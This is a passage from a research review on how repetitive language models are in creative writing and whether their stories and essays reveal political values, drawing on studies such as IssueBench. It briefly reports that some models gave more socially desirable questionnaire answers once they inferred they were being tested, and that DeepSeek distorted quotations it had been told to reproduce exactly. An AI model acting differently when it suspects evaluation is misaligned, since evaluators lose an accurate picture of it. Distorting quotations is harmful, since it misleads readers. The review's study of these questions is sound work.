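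Models are also unusually repetitive when they write about time. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors about 12 subjects chosen in advance. Individual models varied least when they wrote about time, and when all the models' replies were pooled, only "the Internet" and "change" produced less variety. Claude sorted samples of 100 replies per subject by their main idea.

| Subject of the metaphor | Share of replies with the most common idea |
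|---|---|
| Change | 72% |
| Time | 68% |
| The Internet | 63% |
| Love | 41% |
| Hope | 24% |
| Nature | 23% |

In each row, the same 15 models answered almost the same request under the same settings. How similar their answers look depends a great deal on the noun in the request.

### How varied people are

These figures can't be used to judge whether models are more repetitive than people, because neither study includes human replies. The river is one of the oldest images of time, going back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 80% of people would also choose it, the models are writing what people write, whereas if only 20% would, the models have narrowed the choice considerably.

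Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out. They paid people online to answer three of the requests, but came to suspect that language models had written most of the submissions, so they discarded them.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with human stories, using prompts and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. The study used human judgments and three automatic methods to assess how similar the narratives were. The models' stories resembled each other more than the human stories did. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic narrative that was close to individual human stories but lacked the variety of human stories as a group.

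This is better evidence of homogeneity than any similarity threshold, though the comparison may slightly favour people. Contributors to a public forum can read what others have written and may avoid repeating it, while a model in a fresh session has no access to earlier responses.

The right baseline also depends on the question. A large group of human writers is the right comparison for whether AI will make culture more uniform. A claim about one model's values needs a comparison with other models as much as with people. If nearly all models compare time to a river, the image is not evidence of anything distinctive about Claude or Gemini, however reliably each uses it. A comparison with one person who answers the same request 50 times might be fairer still, since few poets would have 50 unrelated ideas about time. Neither study of short replies makes that comparison.

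In their October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues now describe the weaver as a "secondary" cluster and word their claims about baselines and training more cautiously. They leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, post-training, memorised text or something else, and acknowledge that embeddings may not capture all creative variation. They still report "a pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect" in the abstract.

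The point about training matters because the first version had called for developers to change how they train models, on the evidence that a sampling method meant to increase variety had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that this method increases variety, and that rewording the request does help. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the replies that Claude could classify. But Claude could classify fewer of the replies to that prompt, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly found that neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid made stories much more varied. Getting a model to vary its wording seems to be easier than getting it to vary its ideas.

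### Twenty choices out of 200

Choices from a fixed list can be compared without having to judge what counts as the same idea, as free-form texts require. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 200 one-sentence constraints on a story, 50 each for its events, style, characters and setting. A model reads the shuffled list without these headings and picks the 20 most useful constraints for planning one story. Six models did this 160 times under each of three instructions: a basic one, one that stressed quality and one that stressed creativity.

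In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung and colleagues measured how consistent these choices are from run to run. Both papers report 2,880 runs of the same task with the same models. These are apparently the same runs, so the papers shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

The measure of agreement is Jaccard similarity, the number of constraints that two plans share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

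$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical plans score 1, and plans with nothing in common score 0. If two plans of 20 share *s* constraints, they contain 40 − *s* different ones between them, so

$$J = \frac{s}{40 - s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{40J}{1 + J}$$

GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.317, under the quality instruction, so two of its plans shared about 9.6 of their 20 constraints. Qwen-Max had the lowest, 0.082, under the basic instruction, or about 3 shared constraints. If a model picked at random, two plans would share 2 constraints on average, because each constraint in one plan would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the other. The table converts all the published averages to shared constraints.

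| Model | Basic | Quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

All six models choose the same constraints across runs more often than chance would predict, so each favors some constraints over others. But even GPT-5 changes more than half of its plan from one run to the next. A single plan by Qwen-Max is of very little use in predicting its next one.

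Jung and colleagues also report an effective number, which is the number of equally popular constraints that would give the same amount of variety. If *p* is the share of all choices that went to constraint *k*, then

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

GPT-5 used 113 different constraints under the quality instruction, but it used many of them so rarely that its effective number was only 42. Qwen-Max's effective number under the basic instruction was 130. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number for the metaphors, using a formula that gives rare options more weight. It was 6.2 images when they counted everything in the menus, but 1.9 among replies with a single metaphor.

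The two measures in *Narrative Landscape*, consistency and diversity, capture almost the same thing in this task, although Jung and colleagues present them as two dimensions. With 20 choices per run, the average number of constraints that two runs share is 400 divided by the effective number. That gives 9.6 for GPT-5 and 3.1 for Qwen-Max, nearly the same as the figures from the Jaccard scores. A model that scores low on one measure will therefore score high on the other.

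A model can get a high effective number without having broad taste if it tends to pick whatever is near the top of the shuffled list. The researchers also set GPT-5 and o4-mini to high reasoning, which may have made their choices steadier. If so, part of the gap between models comes from the settings.

### Steady in general, variable in detail

Consistency also depends on how closely we look. In *Style over Story*, Jung and colleagues grouped the chosen constraints by type. Models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, and setting constraints 1.28 times as often. An average plan had about seven constraints on style, five on setting and four each on events and characters. Random choice would give five of each. Most models divided their choices in roughly this way, although GPT-4.1 favoured style even more.

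Two plans can share few constraints and still reflect the same general preference. Values are general too, so someone who cares about loyalty could write about a soldier one day and a dog the next. A model could therefore hold a value even if the details of its writing rarely overlap, and the popularity of rivers isn't enough to show that it does.

A preference for style over events is hardly a value in itself, because it concerns how to tell a story. Some narrower preferences come closer to being values. Models chose events that the researchers had tagged as positive changes of direction about twice as often as expected. They also chose urban settings 3.7 times as often as expected, which is surprising because gpt-4o-mini wrote many stories about saving a small town. But gpt-4o-mini wasn't among the six models, and picking a setting from a list is a different task from writing a story.

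A model's preferences can also reflect its view of its own abilities. Jung and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4.1 in some runs which constraints would most improve a story and in others which would be easiest to carry out. It chose style 11% less often when asked about ease, so its preference for style doesn't seem to come from avoiding difficult work, at least if it can judge what it finds difficult.

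One of the firmest habits in the data is that GPT-5 avoids imitating named authors. Ten of the 200 constraints tell the writer to imitate one. A model that picked at random would choose one of these constraints per run on average, but GPT-5 chose none in 480 runs. This could be a matter of taste, or the result of training that makes the model cautious about copying authors, and the count can't distinguish between the two.

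### What instructions change

Jung and colleagues describe the effect of the three instructions on consistency as small compared with the differences between models, which is true of Qwen-Max but not of GPT-4.1. Two GPT-4.1 plans shared 4.7 constraints on average under the basic instruction and 7.9 under the instruction to be creative. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 under the basic instruction.

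When told to be creative, GPT-5 and o4-mini became somewhat more varied, but GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude became more predictable. Under the creativity instruction, the models chose settings 36% more often than under the basic one, events 19% less often and characters 29% less often. They moved away from cities, homes and stations towards surreal or extraterrestrial places, and more often told the story in the second person. Jung and colleagues think that the models follow a stereotype of creativity, in which an unusual setting takes the place of an original plot. If so, a model asked for originality would choose the same few strange settings every time, which could explain why some models became more predictable.

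An extra experiment with GPT-5 distinguishes how consistent the model's choices are from which choices it makes. The researchers gave it one of four descriptions of the kind of writer it should be.

| Writer that GPT-5 had to be | Shared constraints out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Conservative | 12.1 |
| Optimistic | 10.1 |
| Pessimistic | 9.8 |
| Transgressive | 9.6 |

"Conservative" here means a writer who avoids disturbing or divisive subjects and aims for broad appeal, whatever their politics. The hopeful and cynical writers were almost equally consistent, but they favoured clearly different constraints. A reader who saw only the cynical plans could repeat the test 160 times, keep finding the same bleak preferences, and conclude that GPT-5 has a dark outlook, even though a few sentences of instruction had produced those preferences.

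These descriptions were explicit, so nobody who had read them would make that mistake. But a hidden system prompt could have the same effect, and even an ordinary request implies something about the kind of writing the user wants. High consistency shows that a model and prompt together reliably produce a certain result, but not how much of that result the model would carry over to another prompt.

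### From one prompt to the next

Small changes in wording seem to matter less than changes of subject or role. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and collected 20 replies to every version from 42 models. Replies to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, and replies to different wordings 0.78. Paraphrasing probably changes replies more than this 0.04 drop suggests, because even replies that have only the request in common score about 0.71. The drop is roughly a third of the difference between that score and the 0.82 for replies to the same wording. This comparison is loose, since the 0.71 comes from a different set of requests.

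A single text can therefore show how a model usually answers one request without showing how it answers others. If someone asks one of the 15 models for a metaphor about time and gets a river, most further attempts would probably produce a river too, since 85% of the replies with a single metaphor used that image. One reply is usually poor evidence of how often a model makes a choice, and this case is an exception only because other people have already counted hundreds of replies to the same request. The river is still almost no evidence of how the model would write about nature, where the most common idea accounts for fewer than a quarter of the replies, or of how it would write a political poem.

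Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how a model responds to other prompts, so a study of values needs many different prompts as well as many runs. After reading 50 river metaphors from one model, we could predict the 51st with some confidence, but we would still need to ask for a metaphor about food to see how the model handles that subject.

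## Does the slant of requested writing match the answers to political questions?

We can compare a model's poem about rent control with its answers to questions about rent control. This is a more direct test than studying its metaphors about food, which shows whether its habits carry over to a different subject. Since 2024, researchers have made many such comparisons, mostly with essays, news articles and short answers. The writing and the answers usually both lean left of centre in American terms, but they match only loosely, and both change with the wording and language of the request. None of these studies reports results for poems and stories alone, so the evidence about creative writing is indirect.

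### From questionnaires to real requests

Most early studies of models' politics used multiple-choice questionnaires, such as the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis and a social one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues challenged this practice. They found that a model forced to pick from a list of options often took a different stance than when it could answer freely. The finding is dated, since it concerns models from 2024 or earlier, but it is one reason researchers turned to open-ended writing.

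*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) followed it up with 2.49 million realistic requests for political writing. The researchers started with the opening messages of 1.77 million real conversations with chatbots. They used filters and a GPT-4 classifier to narrow these to about 32,000 messages related to politics. A program grouped similar messages, and the researchers read through the groups, discarded spam and other unusable ones, and took one issue from each of the remaining 212. The issues range from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

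Users asked for help with writing in about 8,700 of the political messages. Four graduate students turned these messages into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that implied a stance. They kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes. One user's request for a positive "poeem" about Trump's indictment with the line "fat donald" in it became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". The students produced 3,916 different templates. Essays, papers, stories and scripts are common formats, and one template is for "a very bad and chaotic rap".

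Each issue comes in a neutral wording ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Röttger and colleagues tested eight models that were current in November 2024 on 1,000 of the templates. Each model wrote five texts per prompt at temperature 1, so it produced 5,000 texts for each wording of each issue.

An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled each text as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative or only negative about the issue, or as a refusal. On 500 texts that people had also labelled, it mostly erred by confusing "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition. Llama was also one of the eight models tested, but all eight wrote very similar things, so this matters much less than it would in a study that ranked them.

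### What the models wrote by default

A model had a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue had the same label. With the neutral wording, every model had a majority stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues, and GPT-4o-mini had one on 180.

| Majority stance of gpt-4o-mini | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 12 |
| Mostly positive | 55 |
| Neutral | 69 |
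| Mostly negative | 20 |
| Only negative | 24 |
| No majority | 32 |

gpt-4o-mini took a stance on 111 issues, or about half, counting "neutral" as a stance. It condemned domestic violence and racism, as almost everyone would want, and stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. It was consistently positive about gender diversity and helping the homeless, and also about cutting carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language, which Americans disagree about.

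The 50% threshold can mislead in either direction. If 45% of a model's texts on an issue were only positive and another 45% were mostly positive, the model would have no majority stance, even though 90% of them supported the same side. A model can also have a majority stance when almost half of its texts express other stances.

The wording of the issues may explain part of the pattern. "The ethics of abortion" refers to a debate, so a writer might cover both sides. But "helping the homeless" describes a good deed, and most people who had to write a speech about it would speak in favour, whatever they thought of housing policy. Röttger and colleagues did not have people write texts from the same templates, so we can't tell how much of the models' enthusiasm goes beyond what a hired speechwriter would produce.

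Users who request a particular stance usually get it. When the prompt described the issue as good, gpt-4o-mini consistently wrote positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues, and when the prompt described it as bad, it consistently wrote negative ones on 197. On many issues it regularly added an unrequested caveat from the other side. The more purely positive texts it wrote about an issue when the prompt was neutral, the fewer purely negative ones it wrote when the prompt was negative (the correlation was −0.65). People would show some of this pattern too, because a purely negative essay on helping the homeless is hard to write.

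### Poems and stories inside the average

Röttger and colleagues did not report stances for poems and stories separately from those for essays. The overall figures still set some limits. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the templates ask for creative writing, and that a fraction *S* of all texts on an issue support it. Even if every other text were supportive, the supportive share of the creative texts would have to be at least

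$$\frac{S - (1 - c)}{c}$$

Suppose that *c* is 0.2. If 80% of all texts supported an issue, the lower limit would be zero, because all the supportive texts could be essays. For the legalisation of same-sex marriage, at least 91% of the texts by each model were in favour, which raises the limit to 55%, so most of the creative texts would have to be in favour too. Similarly, gpt-4o-mini rarely wrote anything but neutral texts about the ethics of abortion, so few of its poems and stories on the subject can have taken a side.

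On most issues the figures are less lopsided, and poems could differ a good deal from essays. Covering both sides in turn is more natural in an essay than in a poem. If writing a poem makes a model more likely to take a side, we would expect cases like ChatGPT's early poem about the estate tax, which took a side after ChatGPT had answered that it had no opinion. Sorting the labelled texts by format would show whether this happens in general, without requiring any new texts.

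### Closer to Democrats on 20 issues

To see whether the stances follow party lines, Röttger and colleagues used data from iSideWith, a website where American volunteers vote on political questions. Twenty of its questions matched issues in IssueBench. For each group of voters, they subtracted the share against from the share in favour, and did the same for the models' texts. A score of +1 means everyone is in favour, and −1 means everyone is against.

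All the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. On same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, Democrats +0.96 and Republicans −0.24. Across all 20 issues, gpt-4o-mini was on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.81 from Republicans. The gap is large, but the issues were included only because they were on both lists, and another 20 might give a different average.

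On ten issues the models were more one-sided than the voters of either party. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats split almost evenly (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. A model is more like one author than like a population, which makes this gap less alarming. An opponent of the death penalty who wrote 5,000 texts about it would probably score close to −1.

These results don't show that anyone trained the models to agree with Democrats. Röttger and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec told models to "encourage fairness and kindness", which could lead a model to support same-sex marriage without any reference to a party. They also cite Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be truthful tended to move them to the left.

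### The same requests in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, translated 100 of the templates into Chinese and applied them to 60 new issues. Half of the issues are about China and come from American news, and the other half are about the United States and come from Chinese news. Two American and two Chinese models wrote about every issue in both languages. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the stances.

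The table gives the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
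| Qwen-3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

All four models wrote more favourably about the China-related issues in Chinese, and three changed from negative to positive on balance. Someone who cares about free expression should hold the same view of censorship in any language, so these stances are unlikely to reflect a stable value. Overall, language made slightly more difference than the country where a model was developed.

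Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts make models more critical of the United States, but on average that is true only of DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-4o-mini and Llama wrote more positively about the US-related issues in Chinese than in English. However, a positive text about one of these issues isn't always friendly to the United States, because the issues include closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States.

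The two halves of the table are also unsafe to compare because they cover different issues. American reporters write about subjects such as Chinese cyber-espionage, which few people would write a warm essay about. The comparison between languages avoids this problem because it uses the same issues in each language.

The templates include a letter to one's boss and the plot of a novel. As in the original IssueBench results, the main figures combine all the templates, so we don't know whether the political slant of the novel plots reverses along with that of the letters.

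### The same questions in two formats

IssueBench measures only writing, and testing whether writing matches answers requires putting similar questions to the same models in both forms. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Models rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, and they also answered an open question in at most 50 words. Three LLM judges then placed each open answer on a five-point scale.

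For the seven openly available models in the study, the scores for multiple-choice and written answers had a correlation of 0.58 and were on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. A model's multiple-choice answer is therefore a useful guide to its written one, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the written scores (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

Mistakes by the judges make the formats look less alike than they are. Human readers checked 200 of the written answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the judges' median. If we treat the readers as correct and the judges' errors as random, the correlation between the formats would be

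$$\frac{0.58}{0.85} \approx 0.68$$

without those errors. Perfect agreement is also too strict a standard for the 70.6%. The readers and the judges scored identical texts, and even they put them on the same side only 80.5% of the time.

However, the wording of the questions may have made the formats look more alike. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues deliberately slanted the questions, for instance by writing "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Models tended to move towards the side the wording implied, whichever format they answered in. The two scores would then rise and fall together even if the model had no leaning of its own. The correlation might be lower with neutral questions.

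Switching terms moved the openly available models' answers to the opposite side in 24% of the multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of the written ones. With a single judge, the figure for written answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which one. Three closed models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, changed sides less often. But those results are weak, because two judges who read the same written answer from a closed model agreed on whether it was for, against or neutral only 40% to 58% of the time.

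Models also moved towards the user's politics when the prompt included them. For most of the models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested this way, describing the user as liberal instead of conservative changed the average multiple-choice answer by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the five-point scale. Someone who requests a poem about "illegal immigrants" has therefore given the model a hint about their politics, even without asking for a stance. The study included no requests for poems, though, and a 50-word answer is closer to a questionnaire response than to a story.

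### Principles on a questionnaire, votes on a ballot

Models' explicit political answers don't always agree with each other either. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to two sets of Swiss political questions. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire about policy proposals that most members of the Swiss parliament had also completed. The other was 48 real national referendums, on which the models voted yes or no after reading the government's short official summary.

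Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated the correlation between a party's position in that order and a model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from left to right. For eight leading models, the average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

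A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict its position on the referendums (correlation −0.25). This is weak evidence because, with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6. The average shift to the centre is better supported, since all eight models moved in that direction.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about concrete proposals. This fits Grok and a Mistral model especially well. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and the Mistral model on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This pattern looks like the preference for stability that Rettberg and Wigers saw in AI stories, although their study used a different model and a very different task.

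Memory could explain some of the shift. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training text may have covered most or all of them. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that remembered the results would look centrist, though Barmettler argues that remembering them would not determine which party a model agrees with. The models that Barmettler could test for memorization did about as well on later votes, but two of those comparisons rest on only eight votes each.

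Both tests forced models to choose an answer, so neither measures writing. They matter here because whether poems go beyond a model's answers depends on which answers we compare them with. A mildly centrist poem would be surprising given the questionnaire answers but not given the referendum votes.

### News articles with opinions supplied

*Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) reports the largest gap between answers and writing. Seven models chose between paired left-wing and right-wing statements on 31 topics, then wrote news articles on the same topics. For each set of articles, the model received ten interview statements, with left-wing and right-wing views in proportions from 1:9 to 9:1. GPT-4o scored the slant of each article. The table shows five of the seven models.

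| Model | Chose the left-wing statement | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 62.1% | 34.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 51.5% | 37.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o almost always picked the left-wing statement, but its articles were split almost evenly between left and right. The supplied opinions probably explain much of this. Half of them were left-wing and half right-wing overall, so a model that simply followed the majority in each set would produce an even split. DeepSeek wrote left-leaning articles fairly often even when most of the opinions were right-wing. It went against a right-wing majority 25 percentage points more often than a left-wing one, while GPT-4o showed no such difference.

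DeepSeek also distorted quotations, although the prompt required exact ones. It turned right-wing speakers into left-wing ones 852 times and left-wing speakers into right-wing ones 423 times. GPT-4o often changed speakers' positions too, but almost equally in both directions (572 and 533 times).

Yoo and Shin report that neutral articles were rare even when the opinions were balanced. This is unsurprising, because their instructions described the model as a reporter with a personal stance who "does not strive for neutral coverage". Yoo and Shin also asked for five articles in one reply and allowed any slant. A model might well vary the slant among the five, which would make its totals more even. Five articles from one reply, like the ten tracks on Claude's album, also provide less evidence than five independent ones.

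The experiment shows that a strong lean in forced choices can almost disappear from requested writing when the request supplies the material. A request that only asks for a poem supplies hardly any, so the lean might still appear there.

### Four measures combined

David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, combined three measures of generated text with three political questionnaires. The first measure compared the models' vocabulary with that of members of Congress, where Republicans, for example, talk more about "illegal immigrants" and Democrats more about "gun violence". The second classified the models' policy recommendations as left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and the third recorded how warmly the models wrote about 290 public figures.

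Conversational models leaned left on all four measures, so their writing leaned the same way as their answers. This agreement supports a general lean more strongly than any one measure would. The 290 names also provide much better evidence than the two in the Trump and Biden poems, because a difference across so many people is harder to attribute to one politician's peculiarities.

Each measure has weaknesses. For the vocabulary measure, Rozado notes that the Democrats' favourite phrases may just be more common in everyday English. But in a check on 48 news outlets, the measure had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of their bias. The other two measures of text rely on labels from GPT-4o-mini, whose own lean could affect what it counts as centrist.

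The base models scored near the centre on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado suspects that their often incoherent answers added noise to the questionnaire results. If so, some of the lean existed before post-training, which then strengthened it.

Rozado averaged the four measures into a single ranking of models. An average can't show whether the models that lean furthest in their answers also lean furthest in their writing, so we can't use it to predict one from the other. In addition, the texts in this study were policy proposals and commentary, where a political slant is easier to recognise than in fiction.

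### Tests by Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies test their own models for bias, partly in response to political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its results in November 2025 as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been reporting political bias for each new model since that February, and in November it released an automated version of its test.

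Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* tests a model by sending it pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and comparing the replies. The requests combine many topics with a set of tasks chosen to represent common ways people ask Claude for help. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score depends partly on how well the model engages with opposing views, and Anthropic also looks at how often it refuses. A news report, *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, gives scores of 94% and 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

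The scores depend somewhat on the grader, which was itself a Claude model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The Claude grader was apparently stricter about such replies, so Llama 4's low score may be partly due to that strictness.

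This kind of test compares matching requests, so it would have caught the difference between the Trump and Biden poems. But it can't detect the default stances that IssueBench measures. A model could write equally good essays for and against gender-inclusive language, get full marks, and still favour it whenever a user asked for an essay on the subject without specifying a side.

The scoring also suits some kinds of writing better than others. An analysis should mention opposing views, but a poem in praise of rent control has no obvious place for landlords' objections. A combined score for all tasks doesn't show whether a model treats the two sides as fairly in stories and poems as in essays.

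A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which evaluated ChatGPT's text replies in realistic, open-ended conversations. The Decoder reported that the test used around 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions that ranged from liberal to conservative. GPT-5 mostly stayed neutral, but it sometimes gave personal opinions or one-sided replies to emotionally charged prompts. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap seemed smaller than in earlier models.

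The Decoder describes the prompts as questions, so the test seems to measure explicit political answers more than creative writing. But if charged language leads models to express opinions in conversation, an angry or sentimental request for a poem may also bring out a slant, which a test with only calm requests would miss.

### Gpt-4o-mini's essays and its stories

GPT-4o-mini is the only model in this report whose political writing and fiction researchers have both studied on a large scale. In IssueBench, its writing was closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters on most of the 20 issues. In the 11,800 stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected, its heroines often return home to save the old town and revive its customs. These results may seem to show that its political writing is progressive and its fiction conservative.

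That would be an important finding, but the two studies have little in common besides the model. IssueBench used another model to label texts about political issues, while the other study relied mainly on close reading of stories that weren't about any particular issue. IssueBench also measures requested writing, some of it fiction, rather than explicit political answers, so the contrast may be between two kinds of prompt more than between the model's stories and its stated politics.

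A story can also have a traditional plot without being politically conservative. Voters for the two American parties disagree about same-sex marriage and the death penalty, but a story about a village festival doesn't address either issue. A Democrat can love old buildings and folk dancing. The ecological villages in some of the Norwegian stories even fit quite well with the model's consistently positive texts about environmental sustainability.

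The emphasis on tradition in the stories would conflict with the politics in the essays only if the two supported different answers to the same question. Suppose gpt-4o-mini wrote fifty stories in which two women want to marry at the village festival and the elders object because it breaks with custom. The emphasis on tradition would be compatible with the model's essays on same-sex marriage if the heroine usually sided with the couple, but if she usually sided with the elders, the stories would express a value that those essays do not.

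## Is fiction a better guide to a model's values than what it says?

If gpt-4o-mini's heroines did side with the elders, its stories and essays would express different views on same-sex marriage, and we would need a reason to believe one over the other. People's stated preferences, which are what they say they favour, can also differ from their revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they favour. For example, a shopper might praise vegetables but buy crisps. Researchers now use both terms for language models, and compare what a model says about values with what it chooses in tasks.

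Fiction is neither a clear statement of a model's values nor a clear case of acting on them. A story contains hundreds of choices, but they have no real consequences for the model or anyone else. Its characters state opinions, but a villain's speech isn't the author's view. Whether a story reveals more about a model's values than a direct answer therefore depends on what the model is doing when it writes one.

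### Fiction as a way around trained answers

The best argument for trusting fiction is that companies can train a model to answer political questions carefully, but can't do the same for every decision in a story, such as who owns the factory, who apologises first or which child climbs the tree. A leaning that training has hidden in a model's answers could still show in these small decisions.

Research on bias supports part of this argument. According to *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, a model that avoids openly biased language can still show bias through word choice, themes and descriptions of characters. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), several models wrote bedtime stories for sons and for daughters, with different narrators and cultural settings. The stories for sons contained more agency (acting and deciding), and those for daughters more communion (warmth and closeness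 to others). If asked, a model would almost certainly deny that girls should have fewer adventures than boys.

A model can also change its answers to direct questions when it infers that it is being tested. Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, describe work by Salecha and colleagues on personality questionnaires. GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough questions to infer that they were being tested. A request for a bedtime story gives a model much less reason to infer this, so stories may be less affected.

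However, companies do influence some of the fiction their models write, for example through Claude's instructions about real public figures. The difference between the stories for sons and daughters could also reflect the conventions of children's books rather than the model's values, since the same model might give parents identical advice about boys and girls.

### Fiction as imitation

Sceptics think a language model's stories are never a reliable guide to its values, just as a screenwriter may praise small towns in film after film but be happy in Los Angeles. The model has learned to imitate many voices, such as a priest's or a tax inspector's, so on this view the values in a story belong to whichever voice the prompt called for.

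*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a recent version of this idea, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. On this account, a model can still play many characters after post-training, but one of them, the helpful assistant, has become far more likely than the rest. If that is right, the assistant answers direct questions, while a narrator who suits the genre may tell the stories. Direct answers would then be the better guide to how the model will treat its users, since most of them deal with the assistant.

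Some researchers have looked for these characters in the models' internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had models play 275 roles, such as an editor and a jester, and answer questions meant to show how the roles differ. It then located the ordinary assistant among the roles. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues added stories to the comparison in *Many Are My Names* (2026). They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, while it replied normally, while it played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and while it wrote stories. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise.

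When the model played Poppy or the janitor, many features of the ordinary assistant stayed active, but stories were different. Danilov and colleagues identified a few features that make a text sound more like the assistant, for example by adding offers of help. In the middle and late layers, none of these were among the stories' features. Poppy is therefore partly the assistant, but a character in a story seems to be much less so.

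This is good evidence for the imitation view, but it is narrow. The late layer had only two such features, and each recorded text was 50 tokens long, or about three sentences. More importantly, Danilov and colleagues were looking for differences, so they discarded features that were about equally active in all settings. That step could have removed evidence of a value that the model expressed in everything it wrote.

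### What a model adds to its characters

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a model's own tendencies show in the characters it plays. The researchers took 40 books, scripts and short stories, stopped each one a little past the middle, and described its characters' personalities, relationships and goals in detail. Each of six models then played the whole main cast of every story from that point on, producing 240 replays.

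A judge model identified 3,846 moments when a character made a consequential choice. For each moment, the researchers also had the model act with the same facts and memories but without the character's personality. The judge rated each action on a scale of increasing pressure: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line (by force, threats, theft or deception).

In one story, a town has pumped its lake dry, and Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter and persistent investigator, wants to bring the water back. Suppose she presses an official for answers. If the model would make the same choice without her personality, her persistence made no measurable difference to it.

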